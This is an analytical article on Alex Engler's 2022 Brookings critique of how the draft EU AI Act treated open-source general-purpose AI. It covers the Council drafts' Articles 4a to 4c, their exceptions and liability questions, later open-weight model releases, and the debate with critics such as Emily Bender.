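# Alex Engler's Brookings critique of EU regulation of open-source general-purpose AI

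## The article and the draft law it criticised

*The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* is a commentary by Alex Engler, then a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings published it on its TechTank blog on 24 August 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The article deals with the duties the law would place on people who train a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and release it as open source, so that anyone may download, use, change and share it.

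Engler thought the law should impose no such duties at the point of release. He was reading a draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws. He argued that it would create legal liability for developers of open-source general-purpose AI (GPAI), and that fear of this liability would deter them from releasing models. Large technology companies would then have more influence over the technology's direction, and outside researchers would have fewer models to study. The public would gain little safety, because the Act applies anyway once somebody uses a model in hiring or in a dangerous product.

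Engler's article set off an argument on Twitter, and VentureBeat's *EU AI Act’s possible open-source regulation sparks Twitter debate* reports his side of it. He wanted to exempt the act of open-sourcing a model but regulate any model, open or closed, once somebody used it for something dangerous. He also told the outlet that he had not expected the issue to get any attention.

Brookings made an "editorial revision" to the post on 1 September 2022 but did not say what it had changed. At the foot of the page, it disclosed that Google is a general, unrestricted donor to the institution and stated that donations do not influence its authors' conclusions. Google sold general-purpose AI and had a direct interest in how the Act would treat it, so the disclosure is relevant when considering what Engler was asking for.

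### How the Act sorted AI by use

The European Commission proposes EU laws, the Council and the European Parliament each work out amendments, and the three then negotiate a common text. The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. A working party on telecommunications handled the detailed work in the Council. The country holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency writes "compromise texts" for this group, and the other governments send in comments. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had settled its position by August 2022, so the text Engler criticised was a working draft from the Council, one of the two legislators.

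The Commission based its proposal on what EU documents call a risk-based approach, and the Council of the European Union kept that approach in its July 2022 draft, *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Act would ban a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk AI, and require transparency from certain other systems. Most AI would face no specific requirements.

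The draft Act treated a system as high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU law already required an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. A system was also high-risk if its use was listed in an annex to the Act, which covered parts of employment, migration and law enforcement. Both tests depended on what the system was used for, regardless of its techniques or size.

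Most of the duties fell on the "provider", meaning the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The definition adds "whether for payment or free of charge", so a developer could not avoid being a provider by giving the system away. However, the draft defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a volunteer group might have argued that its work was not commercial.

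The scheme also relied on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool for ranking job applicants has an intended purpose that a regulator can look up on the list. A language model that can draft letters, summarise court judgments and rank job applicants does not fit this scheme well. The Commission's proposal did not mention such systems, which surprised many people, as the journalist Oscar Williams reported in *Inside Europe’s fight for ethical AI*. The burden seemed to fall on whoever put the model to a high-risk use, and legal experts asked how a company could vouch for a model it had bought and had little control over.

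### From Article 52a to Articles 4a to 4c

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, tried to limit the obligations of developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). After receiving written comments from 18 member states, it circulated a compromise text on 29 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under a new Article 52a, placing a GPAI system on the market would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The requirements would apply to whoever gave the system a regulated purpose.

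If a recruitment company took a language model and sold it as a tool for ranking applicants, the company would become the provider and would have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, whether or not it had modified the model. The model's original developer would have no obligations. Slovenia's reason was that the maker of a GPAI system may have little or no influence over whether the finished product complies, as the Council of the European Union (2021) had explained in a progress report a week earlier.

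The exemption applied to a GPAI system "irrespective of whether it is licensed as open source software or otherwise". This wording comes from the accompanying recital (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law), as quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

The reaction was hostile. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the Slovenian text "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers" who could neither inspect the underlying model nor fix it. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, made a similar case. Hundreds of applications could be built on one general-purpose system, so a single flaw would spread to all of them. Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's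 language model, and a small firm might discover a bias like that only after building on the model. The institute wanted an outside body to assess every GPAI system before release. It also assumed that the developers concerned were "almost exclusively large multinational companies" from the US or China. The non-profit and volunteer developers Engler worried about hardly figure in its argument.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian position. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. It also added a definition in Article 3(1b), under which a general-purpose AI system is one whose provider intends it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, answering questions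 or translating. Such a system may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. The definition applies however the system reaches the market, "including as open source software".

Engler objected to those last five words. Slovenia had also mentioned open source, but to include it in an exemption, whereas France made it subject to the duties. Engler also called the definition "quite vague", with some justification, since it sets no threshold of size, cost or capability. Read literally, it could cover a modest speech-recognition model that a university had put online, as well as the largest language models of the day.

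### What Article 4b required

Article 4a told GPAI providers which rules applied to them: those in Article 4b, on top of the Act's general bans and transparency rules. It made no difference whether the provider released only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to others. Article 4b then applied to any GPAI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. In plain words, the provider of such a system had to:

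- run a risk management process throughout the system's life, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reducing them
- meet standards for the data used in training and testing
- write technical documentation, and keep it available to national authorities for ten years after release
- supply instructions and information for users
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
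- carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements
- monitor the system after release, so as to notice when it needed correcting
- cooperate with downstream developers who wanted to build high-risk systems on it, and give them the information they needed to comply.

Providers would carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. They would compare their documentation with the requirements and confirm that their development process matched that documentation. The requirements did not include human oversight, one of the main requirements for ordinary high-risk AI. Providers would have a duty to help downstream developers, but it came with protection for trade secrets, which Edwards thought might leave the duty with almost no practical effect.

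Under the Commission's design, a system was high-risk because of its intended purpose, but Article 4b extended the rules to any GPAI system that "may be used" in a high-risk way. That probably covered every capable language model, since somebody could use one to sift job applications. Under a later paragraph, GPAI providers had to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as the possible high-risk uses of their systems. A company selling a hiring tool has to think through the risks of hiring, whereas the developer of a general model would, on the face of it, have to think through hiring, border control, policing and the rest of the list.

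Two provisions softened the requirements. Providers could take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting them, and risk management, at least in the July 2022 version, covered only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Article 4b also had exceptions, notably for small and medium-sized firms and for providers who ruled out high-risk uses. Its effect on open-source developers would have depended largely on how many of them could use these exceptions.

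Engler's Brookings article summarises the duties accurately but incompletely. He lists risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity. He leaves out conformity assessment, monitoring after release and help for downstream developers, so if anything he understated what the draft required.

Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, told Williams that the French text improved on the Slovenian one but was "still not sufficient" because it applied only some of the requirements, let providers assess themselves and exempted smaller firms. He wanted GPAI to meet every requirement in the Act. By contrast, DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained that most companies using GPAI would not be using it for anything high-risk. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, cited estimates of €100,000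 to €300,000 to make a single piece of AI software comply. These figures come from a lobby group and were not specific to general-purpose models.

The Czech Republic, which took over from France in July 2022, kept the arrangement. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), written for the other governments, listed four unsettled issues, which did not include GPAI: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. The compromise text that followed, document 11124/22, went before the working party on 20 July. It left Articles 4a to 4c almost unchanged and kept the words about open source in the definition. Member states had until 2 September to comment, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review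 European Commission’s powers*. Engler's article came out nine days before that deadline.

### The Council's reasons, and the approach Engler wanted back

Engler accepted that the Council had reasons to act. General-purpose models were improving quickly and appearing in new products. People worried about disinformation and deepfakes, though he thought these uses less common. Training on enormous datasets had made the models' behaviour harder to understand. Some companies offered their models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send data and receive answers but not examine the model. Developers building on such a model would struggle to show that their own products met the Act's requirements.

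The last of these reasons is closest to what the Council had written. In a progress report of 16 May 2022, the Council of the European Union (2022) explained the French articles as a way to balance obligations between those who make GPAI systems and those who build high-risk products on them, with "a fair distribution of responsibilities" along the chain. That section of the report does not mention disinformation or deepfakes. Engler wrote that the Council "appears concerned" about opacity, and he seems to have supplied some of the motives himself. The problem of access is worst with closed models, which helped his case. He argued that even a well-documented model behind an API may be harder to use safely than an open-source one.

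Engler is less careful in his closing recommendation, which credits the wrong institution. He wrote that the "European Council's former approach", which he described as exempting open-source AI until somebody uses it for a high-risk application, would lead to far better outcomes. The European Council, a separate body from the Council of the EU, brings together heads of state or government to set the Union's general direction and does not draft or amend laws. The Slovenian text cites it in that role, as the source of the aim that Europe should lead the world in trustworthy AI. The approach Engler had in mind came from either the Commission's proposal, which he credited by name on Twitter, or Slovenia's Article 52a, the first text to spell it out.

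The slip over names is harmless, but the description of the approach matters more. Neither the Commission nor Slovenia had singled out open source. Article 52a covered all general-purpose AI, so restoring it would have exempted GPT-3 and Google's models from the new duties, as well as models that volunteers had put online. Engler knew this, since elsewhere in the article he objects to the Council's treatment of GPAI "open-source and otherwise". Restoring Article 52a would also have suited Google, which, according to Williams, had welcomed the Commission's approach and wanted to be required only to give information to the companies that used its models. Nothing suggests that the donation shaped Engler's article, whose stated aim was to reduce the control that firms like Google had over the field.

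The recommendation can therefore mean two things. The Council could have kept Articles 4a to 4c for companies that sell access to their models and exempted developers who publish theirs. Or it could have dropped the articles and returned the whole burden to downstream developers, leaving them with the problem that Edwards had described. Engler's arguments about research and concentrated power support an exemption for open-source models. His appeal to the risk-based approach, if it succeeds, applies equally to closed models.

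## Would the draft have deterred developers from releasing open models?

In his Brookings article, Engler argued that open source should be treated differently because the draft would deter developers from releasing models. He wrote that the Council's duties would apply even to people who give a model away, and that the two exceptions he found in the draft would not exempt them. They would face liability both from national regulators, who might interpret the Act strictly, and from companies that had built on their models, which might sue them to shift the blame if a product caused a disaster. He argued that these risks would give developers a strong reason not to release their models, "or possibly any software that contains a GPAI model".

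Engler's argument is weakest on the draft's exceptions. He overstated what one of them required, and he did not mention another that exempted small and medium-sized enterprises outright.

### Whether a free release counted

A developer had duties under the draft only after placing a system on the EU market or putting it into service. Placing on the market had to involve a commercial activity, a term the draft's list of definitions does not include. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services is plainly acting commercially, and a group of students who train one in their spare time probably is not. A non-profit that depends on corporate donations is harder to classify.

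A developer could also be covered by putting a system into service. The Council of the European Union defined this, without mentioning commerce, as supplying a system for first use "directly to the user" or for the developer's own use. It was unclear whether uploading a model to a public website counted as supplying it directly to everyone who downloaded it, so a cautious lawyer would not have assured a developer either way.

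EU legislators later dealt with the same question in other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, as the European Commission explains. Under the Act's recitals, supplying such software is commercial only if its maker monetises it (European Union, 2024). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, is similar. Under its recitals, uploading free software to an open repository does not by itself put it on the market, and a non-profit that supplies such software is normally not acting commercially. Charging a price or collecting personal data for most purposes makes the supply commercial.

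Neither law governs the AI Act, and both came after Engler's article, but they suggest that volunteers would have had a decent argument under the 2022 draft. They also show that a few words could have settled the question. The only wording on open source in the Council's GPAI articles and definition supported the opposite conclusion.

### Three exceptions, one of which Engler missed

Article 2(6) of the draft excluded AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(7) exempted other research and development, provided it did not lead to placing a system on the market or putting it into service. Engler objected that open-source developers mostly want to build things that people use, so an exception confined to research would give them less reason to contribute. His reading of the exception is fair, since one of the draft's recitals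 confirms that being useful for research does not by itself exempt a system from the Act.

The organisations Engler was defending were more hopeful about these paragraphs. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 position paper, welcomed Article 2(6) and (7) as clarifying that open, collaborative development would not count as placing a system on the market. Its signatories were EleutherAI, a research group that began as volunteers, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, GitHub and three other organisations. But Article 2(7) protects research only until a system is placed on the market, so their reading works only if uploading a finished model does not count as doing that. This depends on whether the upload is a commercial activity.

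Engler described the exception in Article 4c as available to developers who "ban and manage to prevent misuse of the model", and said that no open-source developer could do this. Article 4c required less than that, because it exempted a provider from Article 4b if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The provider did not have to monitor users, and had to act only if it detected, or was told about, "statistically significant trends of market misuse".

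However, two other conditions in Article 4c support part of Engler's conclusion. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Anyone who releases a capable language model has some reason to think so. Once a provider knew of a trend of misuse, it also had to take "all necessary measures" to stop it. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer, but a developer who has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies already in circulation. The developer can still take down its own copy and change the licence for the next version.

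Engler left out the exception in Article 55a(3), which said that Article 4b "shall not apply to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises". The Council of the European Union had listed this exception among the main changes in the French text of May 2022. The draft took its definition of these enterprises from a 2003 Commission recommendation, which counts any entity engaged in an economic activity as an enterprise, whatever its legal form. To qualify for the exception, an enterprise must have fewer than 250 staff and stay within certain financial limits.

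This removes a large part of the problem. A small project that acts commercially is probably an enterprise that the exemption would cover, and one that does not can argue that it has placed nothing on the market. The duties would still have applied to large companies, and perhaps to universities, public research institutes and any non-commercial group that a regulator decided had put a model into service. Large companies matter to Engler's argument because he gave Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 as examples of open releases and expected fewer open releases from firms as the technology became more commercial. But a large company that already sold a model through an API would have had to meet the Article 4b duties anyway, so publishing the weights as well would have added little paperwork.

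Engler's article does not mention the exemption, though he could have argued that it might not survive the negotiations. In its comments on the July text, Italy questioned a neighbouring clause that spared microenterprises from running a quality management system, and argued that a provider's size should not matter once its system counts as high-risk. Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators, disliked the exemption for smaller firms.

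### BLOOM under the draft

Engler called the release of BLOOM, a large language model covering 46 human languages, the most promising of the non-profit efforts. It came from BigScience, a year-long research workshop supported by Hugging Face and other companies. Engler counted over 900 researchers, while EleutherAI and its co-signatories counted over 1,200, in more than 30 working groups. The researchers trained the model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time, and released it free of charge. Its "Responsible AI License" restricts how people may use it, so it is strictly an open-weight model rather than an open-source one.

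BLOOM fits the draft's definition of a general-purpose system, and somebody could build a hiring tool on it, so its provider would fall under Article 4b unless an exception applied. It is much less clear who the provider was. BigScience might count as a "body" under the draft's definition, but it is hard to see whom a regulator would fine. Hugging Face is the obvious alternative. The French state supplied the computer but did not develop the model.

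If a regulator had chosen Hugging Face, the regulator could have called the release commercial even though nobody paid, because hosting models is part of the company's business. But Hugging Face would then be an enterprise, and if it was within the size limits, Article 55a(3) would have exempted it from Article 4b. If the regulator had chosen BigScience, the release would have looked less commercial. But if the regulator still thought the Act applied, a temporary workshop running on a public grant would have struggled to show that it was an enterprise of any size. The draft would have protected a startup better than a scientific collaboration, which France presumably did not intend.

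Relying on the research exception would have been risky. EleutherAI and the other signatories described BLOOM as "first and foremost" a research artifact, but they added that such models are intended for downstream use after adaptation. Outside researchers have adapted BLOOM to new languages and built it into a chat system. It would be hard to argue that research was its sole purpose.

Article 4c might have worked better. The licence already restricted some uses, and BigScience could have added a sentence to the documentation ruling out every high-risk use on the Act's list. It would still have had to persuade a regulator that it had no good reason to expect misuse, but a licence that forbids particular misuses is some evidence that the developer foresaw them.

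Engler also thought that using a French government supercomputer made BLOOM "more exposed to the new regulations". The draft gives this little support, because it applied to anyone who placed a system on the EU market, wherever they were established, and the computer's location made no difference. He may have meant that a French regulator would have found it easier to pursue people in Paris than volunteers in America.

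Article 4b would probably not have applied to BLOOM's developers, on one ground or another. But they could not have been sure of that before releasing the model, and a risk that a lawyer would call small may well deter a group without a legal department. To that extent, Engler is right to worry about how regulators would read the Act.

### Whether anyone would sue

His other worry, that a downstream company would sue a developer, met with more disbelief. In September 2022, people on mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, discussed a news item about the draft's possible chilling effect. One wrote that the Act could "spell disaster" for open-source development. Bolleman (2022), who had read the proposed law in Dutch, thought a company was unlikely to win a lawsuit against an open-source developer.

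Bolleman gave the example of Alice, who publishes a small AI program that scores English tests for learners. Bart builds it into software that decides whether applicants' English is good enough for university, which is a high-risk use. Bart must produce the documentation the Act requires, and if he can't do that for Alice's program, he is not allowed to use it. If he uses it anyway, he bears the legal risk. He could still sue Alice, which might be painful for her, but open-source licences nearly always disclaim any warranty, and Bolleman thought developers already faced the risk of hopeless lawsuits.

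Berezovskyi (2022) asked whether anyone had consulted an EU lawyer before spreading the alarm, noting that neither he nor Engler was a lawyer. He compared the draft to IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. Nobody claims, he argued, that this standard exposes the developers of GCC, a free compiler, to lawsuits from a vendor whose safety-critical system fails because of a compiler bug.

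Both replies are persuasive about lawsuits in general but don't account for the Council's changes. Berezovskyi searched the Commission's 2021 proposal for mentions of open source and found none, because the words were in the Council's draft. Bolleman's Alice had written a program for a single purpose, so Article 4b would not have applied to her. If she had published a general-purpose model and fallen outside the exceptions, she would have had legal duties of her own, and Bart could have pointed to any she had neglected. But the draft gave Bart no right to damages. He would have needed a claim under a contract or national liability law, and the disclaimer in Alice's licence would have been an obstacle.

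The EU's new product liability directive has since made Engler's scenario less likely, though no court has tested it yet because it applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. If a company builds such software into a product that injures somebody, the victim can claim against the company but not the developer. The company could not then use the directive to recover the compensation from volunteer developers, because it allows recovery only from others who are liable under it.

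Firms that publish models as part of their business get no such protection. A disclaimer in the licence does not shield them from claims by injured people. A small firm can ask the companies that build on its software to waive their right to recover money from it, though a court would have to decide whether a standard open-source licence counts as a waiver. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the directive usually would not cover a biased hiring tool.

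BLOOM may not qualify as free software because its licence restricts how it can be used. In its recitals, the European Union describes free software as software that anyone may run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve. BLOOM's developers could still argue that they never placed it on the market, but they would have to prove this.

National law still governs claims that depend on fault. In September 2022, a month after Engler's article, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier to win, partly by letting courts presume a causal link where a defendant had broken certain duties. It has since withdrawn the proposal. If both that directive and Article 4b had become law, missing paperwork might have counted against an open-source developer in court, and Engler's fear of lawsuits would have been much more reasonable.

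### What a volunteer project could not do

One participant in the W3C discussion, a Google employee, asked whether any actual open-source AI projects had responded to the draft. The 2023 position paper is the most detailed response. Its main target was the Parliament's version of the Act, which put duties on developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Council called general-purpose AI. EleutherAI and its co-signatories identified four duties that a volunteer project would struggle to meet:

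- A quality management system, which they considered the biggest obstacle, normally presupposes a finished product and needs staff who know both the law and the technology.
- Independent auditors cost money, if the text meant that developers had to hire them.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure the energy and other resources that training consumes, and volunteers usually borrow the cluster.
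- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years. EleutherAI itself had no legal existence for nearly three years.

Only the ten-year rule also appeared in the draft that Engler criticised. Article 4b let providers assess themselves and did not require them to have a quality management system or log resources. The signatories said that the Council's approach created "similar challenges", but they did not discuss its individual duties. They could have pointed to Article 4b's requirements to monitor a system after release and to help downstream developers comply. People who publish weights do not see who uses them, and open-source developers have traditionally had no obligation to help the companies that use their work.

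Other warnings were broader. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* raised the possibility that the Act would regulate upstream projects as if they were commercial products. Creative Commons feared that the Act could impede even the sharing of components in public repositories, though it did not want to fully exempt the use of open AI. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI certification body ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the Act was the "death of open source".

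GitHub and Hugging Face both host open models and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Their account of how volunteer projects work is still believable, and EleutherAI could speak from experience. The account is evidence that compliance would have been hard, but it doesn't show how many projects would have stopped releasing models rather than ignore the rules or rely on an exception.

### What developers have done since

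Engler offered no data on whether the draft would have deterred developers. He cited no survey of developers and no project that had cancelled a release because of the draft. The draft never became law, so nobody can directly measure the effect it would have had.

Developers kept releasing open models while the EU was negotiating the regulation. By the time of the position paper, Hugging Face hosted more than 250,000 models, and the signatories estimated that several hundred open models met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model. EleutherAI had recently published Pythia, a set of 16 language models for research, with 154 intermediate versions of each. This is only weak evidence that the draft would not have deterred releases, since developers had no duties yet and could hope for a better text.

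The Act's duties for GPAI models began to apply in August 2025. They differ from Article 4b and partly exempt open-source models, so events since then don't test the 2022 draft either. At least one large developer, the Chinese technology company Tencent, has withheld models from Europe. In January 2025, it released Hunyuan 3D 2.0 under a licence that "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent, 2025). Its licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, released in September 2025 after the GPAI duties had taken effect, contains the same exclusion.

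These licences are weak evidence of the AI Act's effect on open releases. Tencent excluded the EU months before the GPAI duties applied, and it also excluded the UK, where the Act is not in force. The clause includes no reason for the exclusions. Tencent is also a very different developer from the volunteers and non-profits Engler had in mind.

The licences illustrate Engler's point to VentureBeat that developers could still release a model outside the EU, in which case the EU's requirements would have "a very minimal impact". He was arguing that the rules would not make anyone safer, but releasing models outside the EU would also limit the harm he predicted. If developers respond to European rules as Tencent did, researchers elsewhere keep their access to the models, while those in Europe lose their legal right to use them.

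## Should the law regulate the release of a model or its use?

Engler's second argument was that the law did not need to regulate the release of an open model, because the Act would apply anyway once somebody put the model to a high-risk use. He also thought open models did the public enough good that the law should leave their release alone. Neither reason depends on how much the Council's duties would have cost developers.

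Engler wanted to exempt the act of open-sourcing a model, but not its later use. Under his approach, if a university published a language model and a recruitment company used it to build a tool for ranking applicants, the university would have no duties when it published the model, and the company would have all the duties that come with high-risk AI. If the university later used the model to select students, it would take on the same duties for that use.

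Engler set out the exemption in more detail in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which he wrote with Andrea Renda for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The paper proposed to exempt anyone who puts an entire model online for download under an open-source licence, but not anyone who only offers free access through an API. Engler and Renda approved of similar amendments from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee because these would not exempt a developer who went on to use the model commercially, for instance by helping a company deploy it. They headed the recommendation "Exempt open-source AI models from all AI Act requirements", which is much broader than the text under it, and Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022) repeats the broad version in its summary.

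The CEPS paper also mentions the exemption for small and medium-sized enterprises, which Engler had left out of his article five weeks earlier. By the time the paper came out, he was arguing that the draft could have a chilling effect because researchers and developers might not know whether they qualified for its exceptions.

### Power, knowledge and the open models of 2026

In his Brookings article, Engler estimated that a general-purpose model might cost many millions of dollars to develop, which very few institutions could afford. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that had released a language model called ELMo, had just announced that it might move away from such work. That left few projects outside the large companies besides EleutherAI and BLOOM. Engler thought BLOOM's 46 languages showed what could change when a wider group decided what to build.

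His other reason was that open models add to public knowledge about AI. Researchers had used open language models to show how bias appears in a model's word associations, to compare how reliably models write code, and to measure the carbon emissions from AI development. He doubted that companies would allow equally critical work by their own staff, and pointed to Google, which dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru after a conflict over criticism of its language models. His YouTube example is weaker, because the video creators who showed that the company was unfairly withholding advertising income from LGBTQ content did so by testing YouTube from outside. An open model might help people design such tests, but they don't need one.

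The argument about knowledge has held up well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues focus mostly on the dangers of open-weight models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), but they agree that these models allow more open research and testing. They cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

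Engler predicted that companies would release fewer models as the technology became more commercial. His prediction fits Google and OpenAI, the two companies he named. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that both now keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI has still published the weights of a less capable model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

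It was wrong as a prediction about companies in general. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *China Focus* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available through Moonshot's API in October, it scored 55 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), no model with open weights, or about to have them, had come so close to the frontier before. Moonshot had published the weights by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

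Western companies have done the same. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French company Mistral published Large 4's weights in late October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work. On a coding test that Amazon (2026) built from its own business, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, compared with 59% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5.

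Engler seems to have assumed that a company must choose between selling a model and giving it away, but Amazon does both with Ergo. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download the model or pay to run it on Amazon's cloud, where the company is preparing a faster version on its own chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines.

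Commercial pressure has instead affected the licences. Moonshot requires large-scale business users of Kimi K3 to buy a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4. Engler and Renda's exemption required an open-source licence, so it would probably not have covered Kimi K3 and might not have covered Large 4.

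It is harder to say whether these releases have spread power as Engler hoped. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, by Xinhua's account. Many people are therefore building on models they did not have to train. But the strongest open models come from well-funded companies. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and even a compressed version needs four such chips to run. CFG warns that if Europe simply adopts Chinese models, it will replace its dependence on American companies with another dependence.

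### The exchange with Emily Bender

Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington and a regular critic of how the media cover AI, started the Twitter debate in 2022 with a thread about a news item that quoted Engler. According to VentureBeat, she said she could not judge whether the Act would work because she was not a lawyer and had not studied it. But she complained that people still pretended innovation needed no regulation to direct it away from exploitative and harmful practices.

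Engler answered that he favoured regulating AI but did not think regulating models "at the point of open-sourcing helps at all". The duties would make open releases harder without stopping companies from selling closed models through APIs. He wrote that "we end up with more OpenAIs" and fewer open alternatives.

Bender replied that if the regulation was partly meant to produce documentation, only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She also considered a compromise under which the law would ban commercial products built on poorly documented models and leave the liability with the companies selling them. But this would do nothing about private individuals who downloaded a model and used it to flood websites with toxic content. Her examples of such models were Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the internet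 forum 4chan. She wanted strict rules for Google and Meta too, but she did not think open-source developers should have "free rein".

Engler also told VentureBeat that developers could release a model outside the EU, and that a well-built model that met every requirement could still do harm in malicious hands. He said that spammers had for at least 20 years been using software that automates a web browser, and nobody had found an easy way to regulate that. He also pointed out that the Act was not designed to slow the spread of large models. The EU had not said in the Act that their proliferation was dangerous, and Engler said "that would be one thing" if it had.

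This is a fair reading of the 2022 draft, whose duties for GPAI depended on possible high-risk uses such as hiring, but it leaves open whether a better law could deal with proliferation. Bender's private individuals would also have escaped the rules on use that Engler preferred, because the Commission's definition of "user" excluded people using AI for a "personal non-professional activity".

None of the answers VentureBeat reports deals with documentation. Engler's approach gives developers some incentive to document their models, much as Bender's compromise would. A company selling a hiring tool has to meet the Act's standards for training data, so it has good reason to avoid a model whose developer has published nothing about the data. But this does not help when every suitable model is poorly documented, or when the developer does not care whether anyone uses the model for hiring.

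### Does the value of open models justify an exemption?

Alek Tarkowski (2022), director of strategy at Open Future, raised a more basic objection on a public policy mailing list that October. He thought Engler had made a good case for the value of open-source models but had not explained why the law should not regulate them, beyond the general argument that regulation stifles innovation. Tarkowski wanted to see which features of open-source development solved the problems the regulation was meant to solve. He saw reasons for stronger governance of open-source AI but was not sure it should come through regulation.

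The objection is a good one, since cars and medicines are valuable too. But it is slightly unfair to Engler, who had made one argument of the kind Tarkowski asked for. The Council worried that companies could not examine the models they were building on, and anyone can examine an open model. This only partly resolves the problem, because a published model does not normally include its training data, as Engler and Renda acknowledge. A downstream developer can test how the model behaves but may still not know what went into it.

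In April 2023, several months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) opposed Engler's position in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, urging the EU not to exempt the original developers of GPAI from the Act. The AI Now Institute, whose staff helped to lead the work, published the brief, and the Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and organisations as signatories. Engler had used Google's dismissal of Gebru as an argument for open models. Irene Solaiman, policy director at Hugging Face, also contributed to the brief, so people who worked on open models did not all agree with Engler.

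Gebru and colleagues argued that some risks come from the data and design choices made when a model is first developed. A model may produce hate speech, or repeat phone numbers and medical documents that it memorised during training, whatever product a company builds on it. Downstream developers usually cannot inspect the training data and often lack the resources to fix the problems they find. Gebru and colleagues also called the exception in Article 4c for developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions a "dangerous loophole". Engler had dismissed the same exception as useless to open-source developers.

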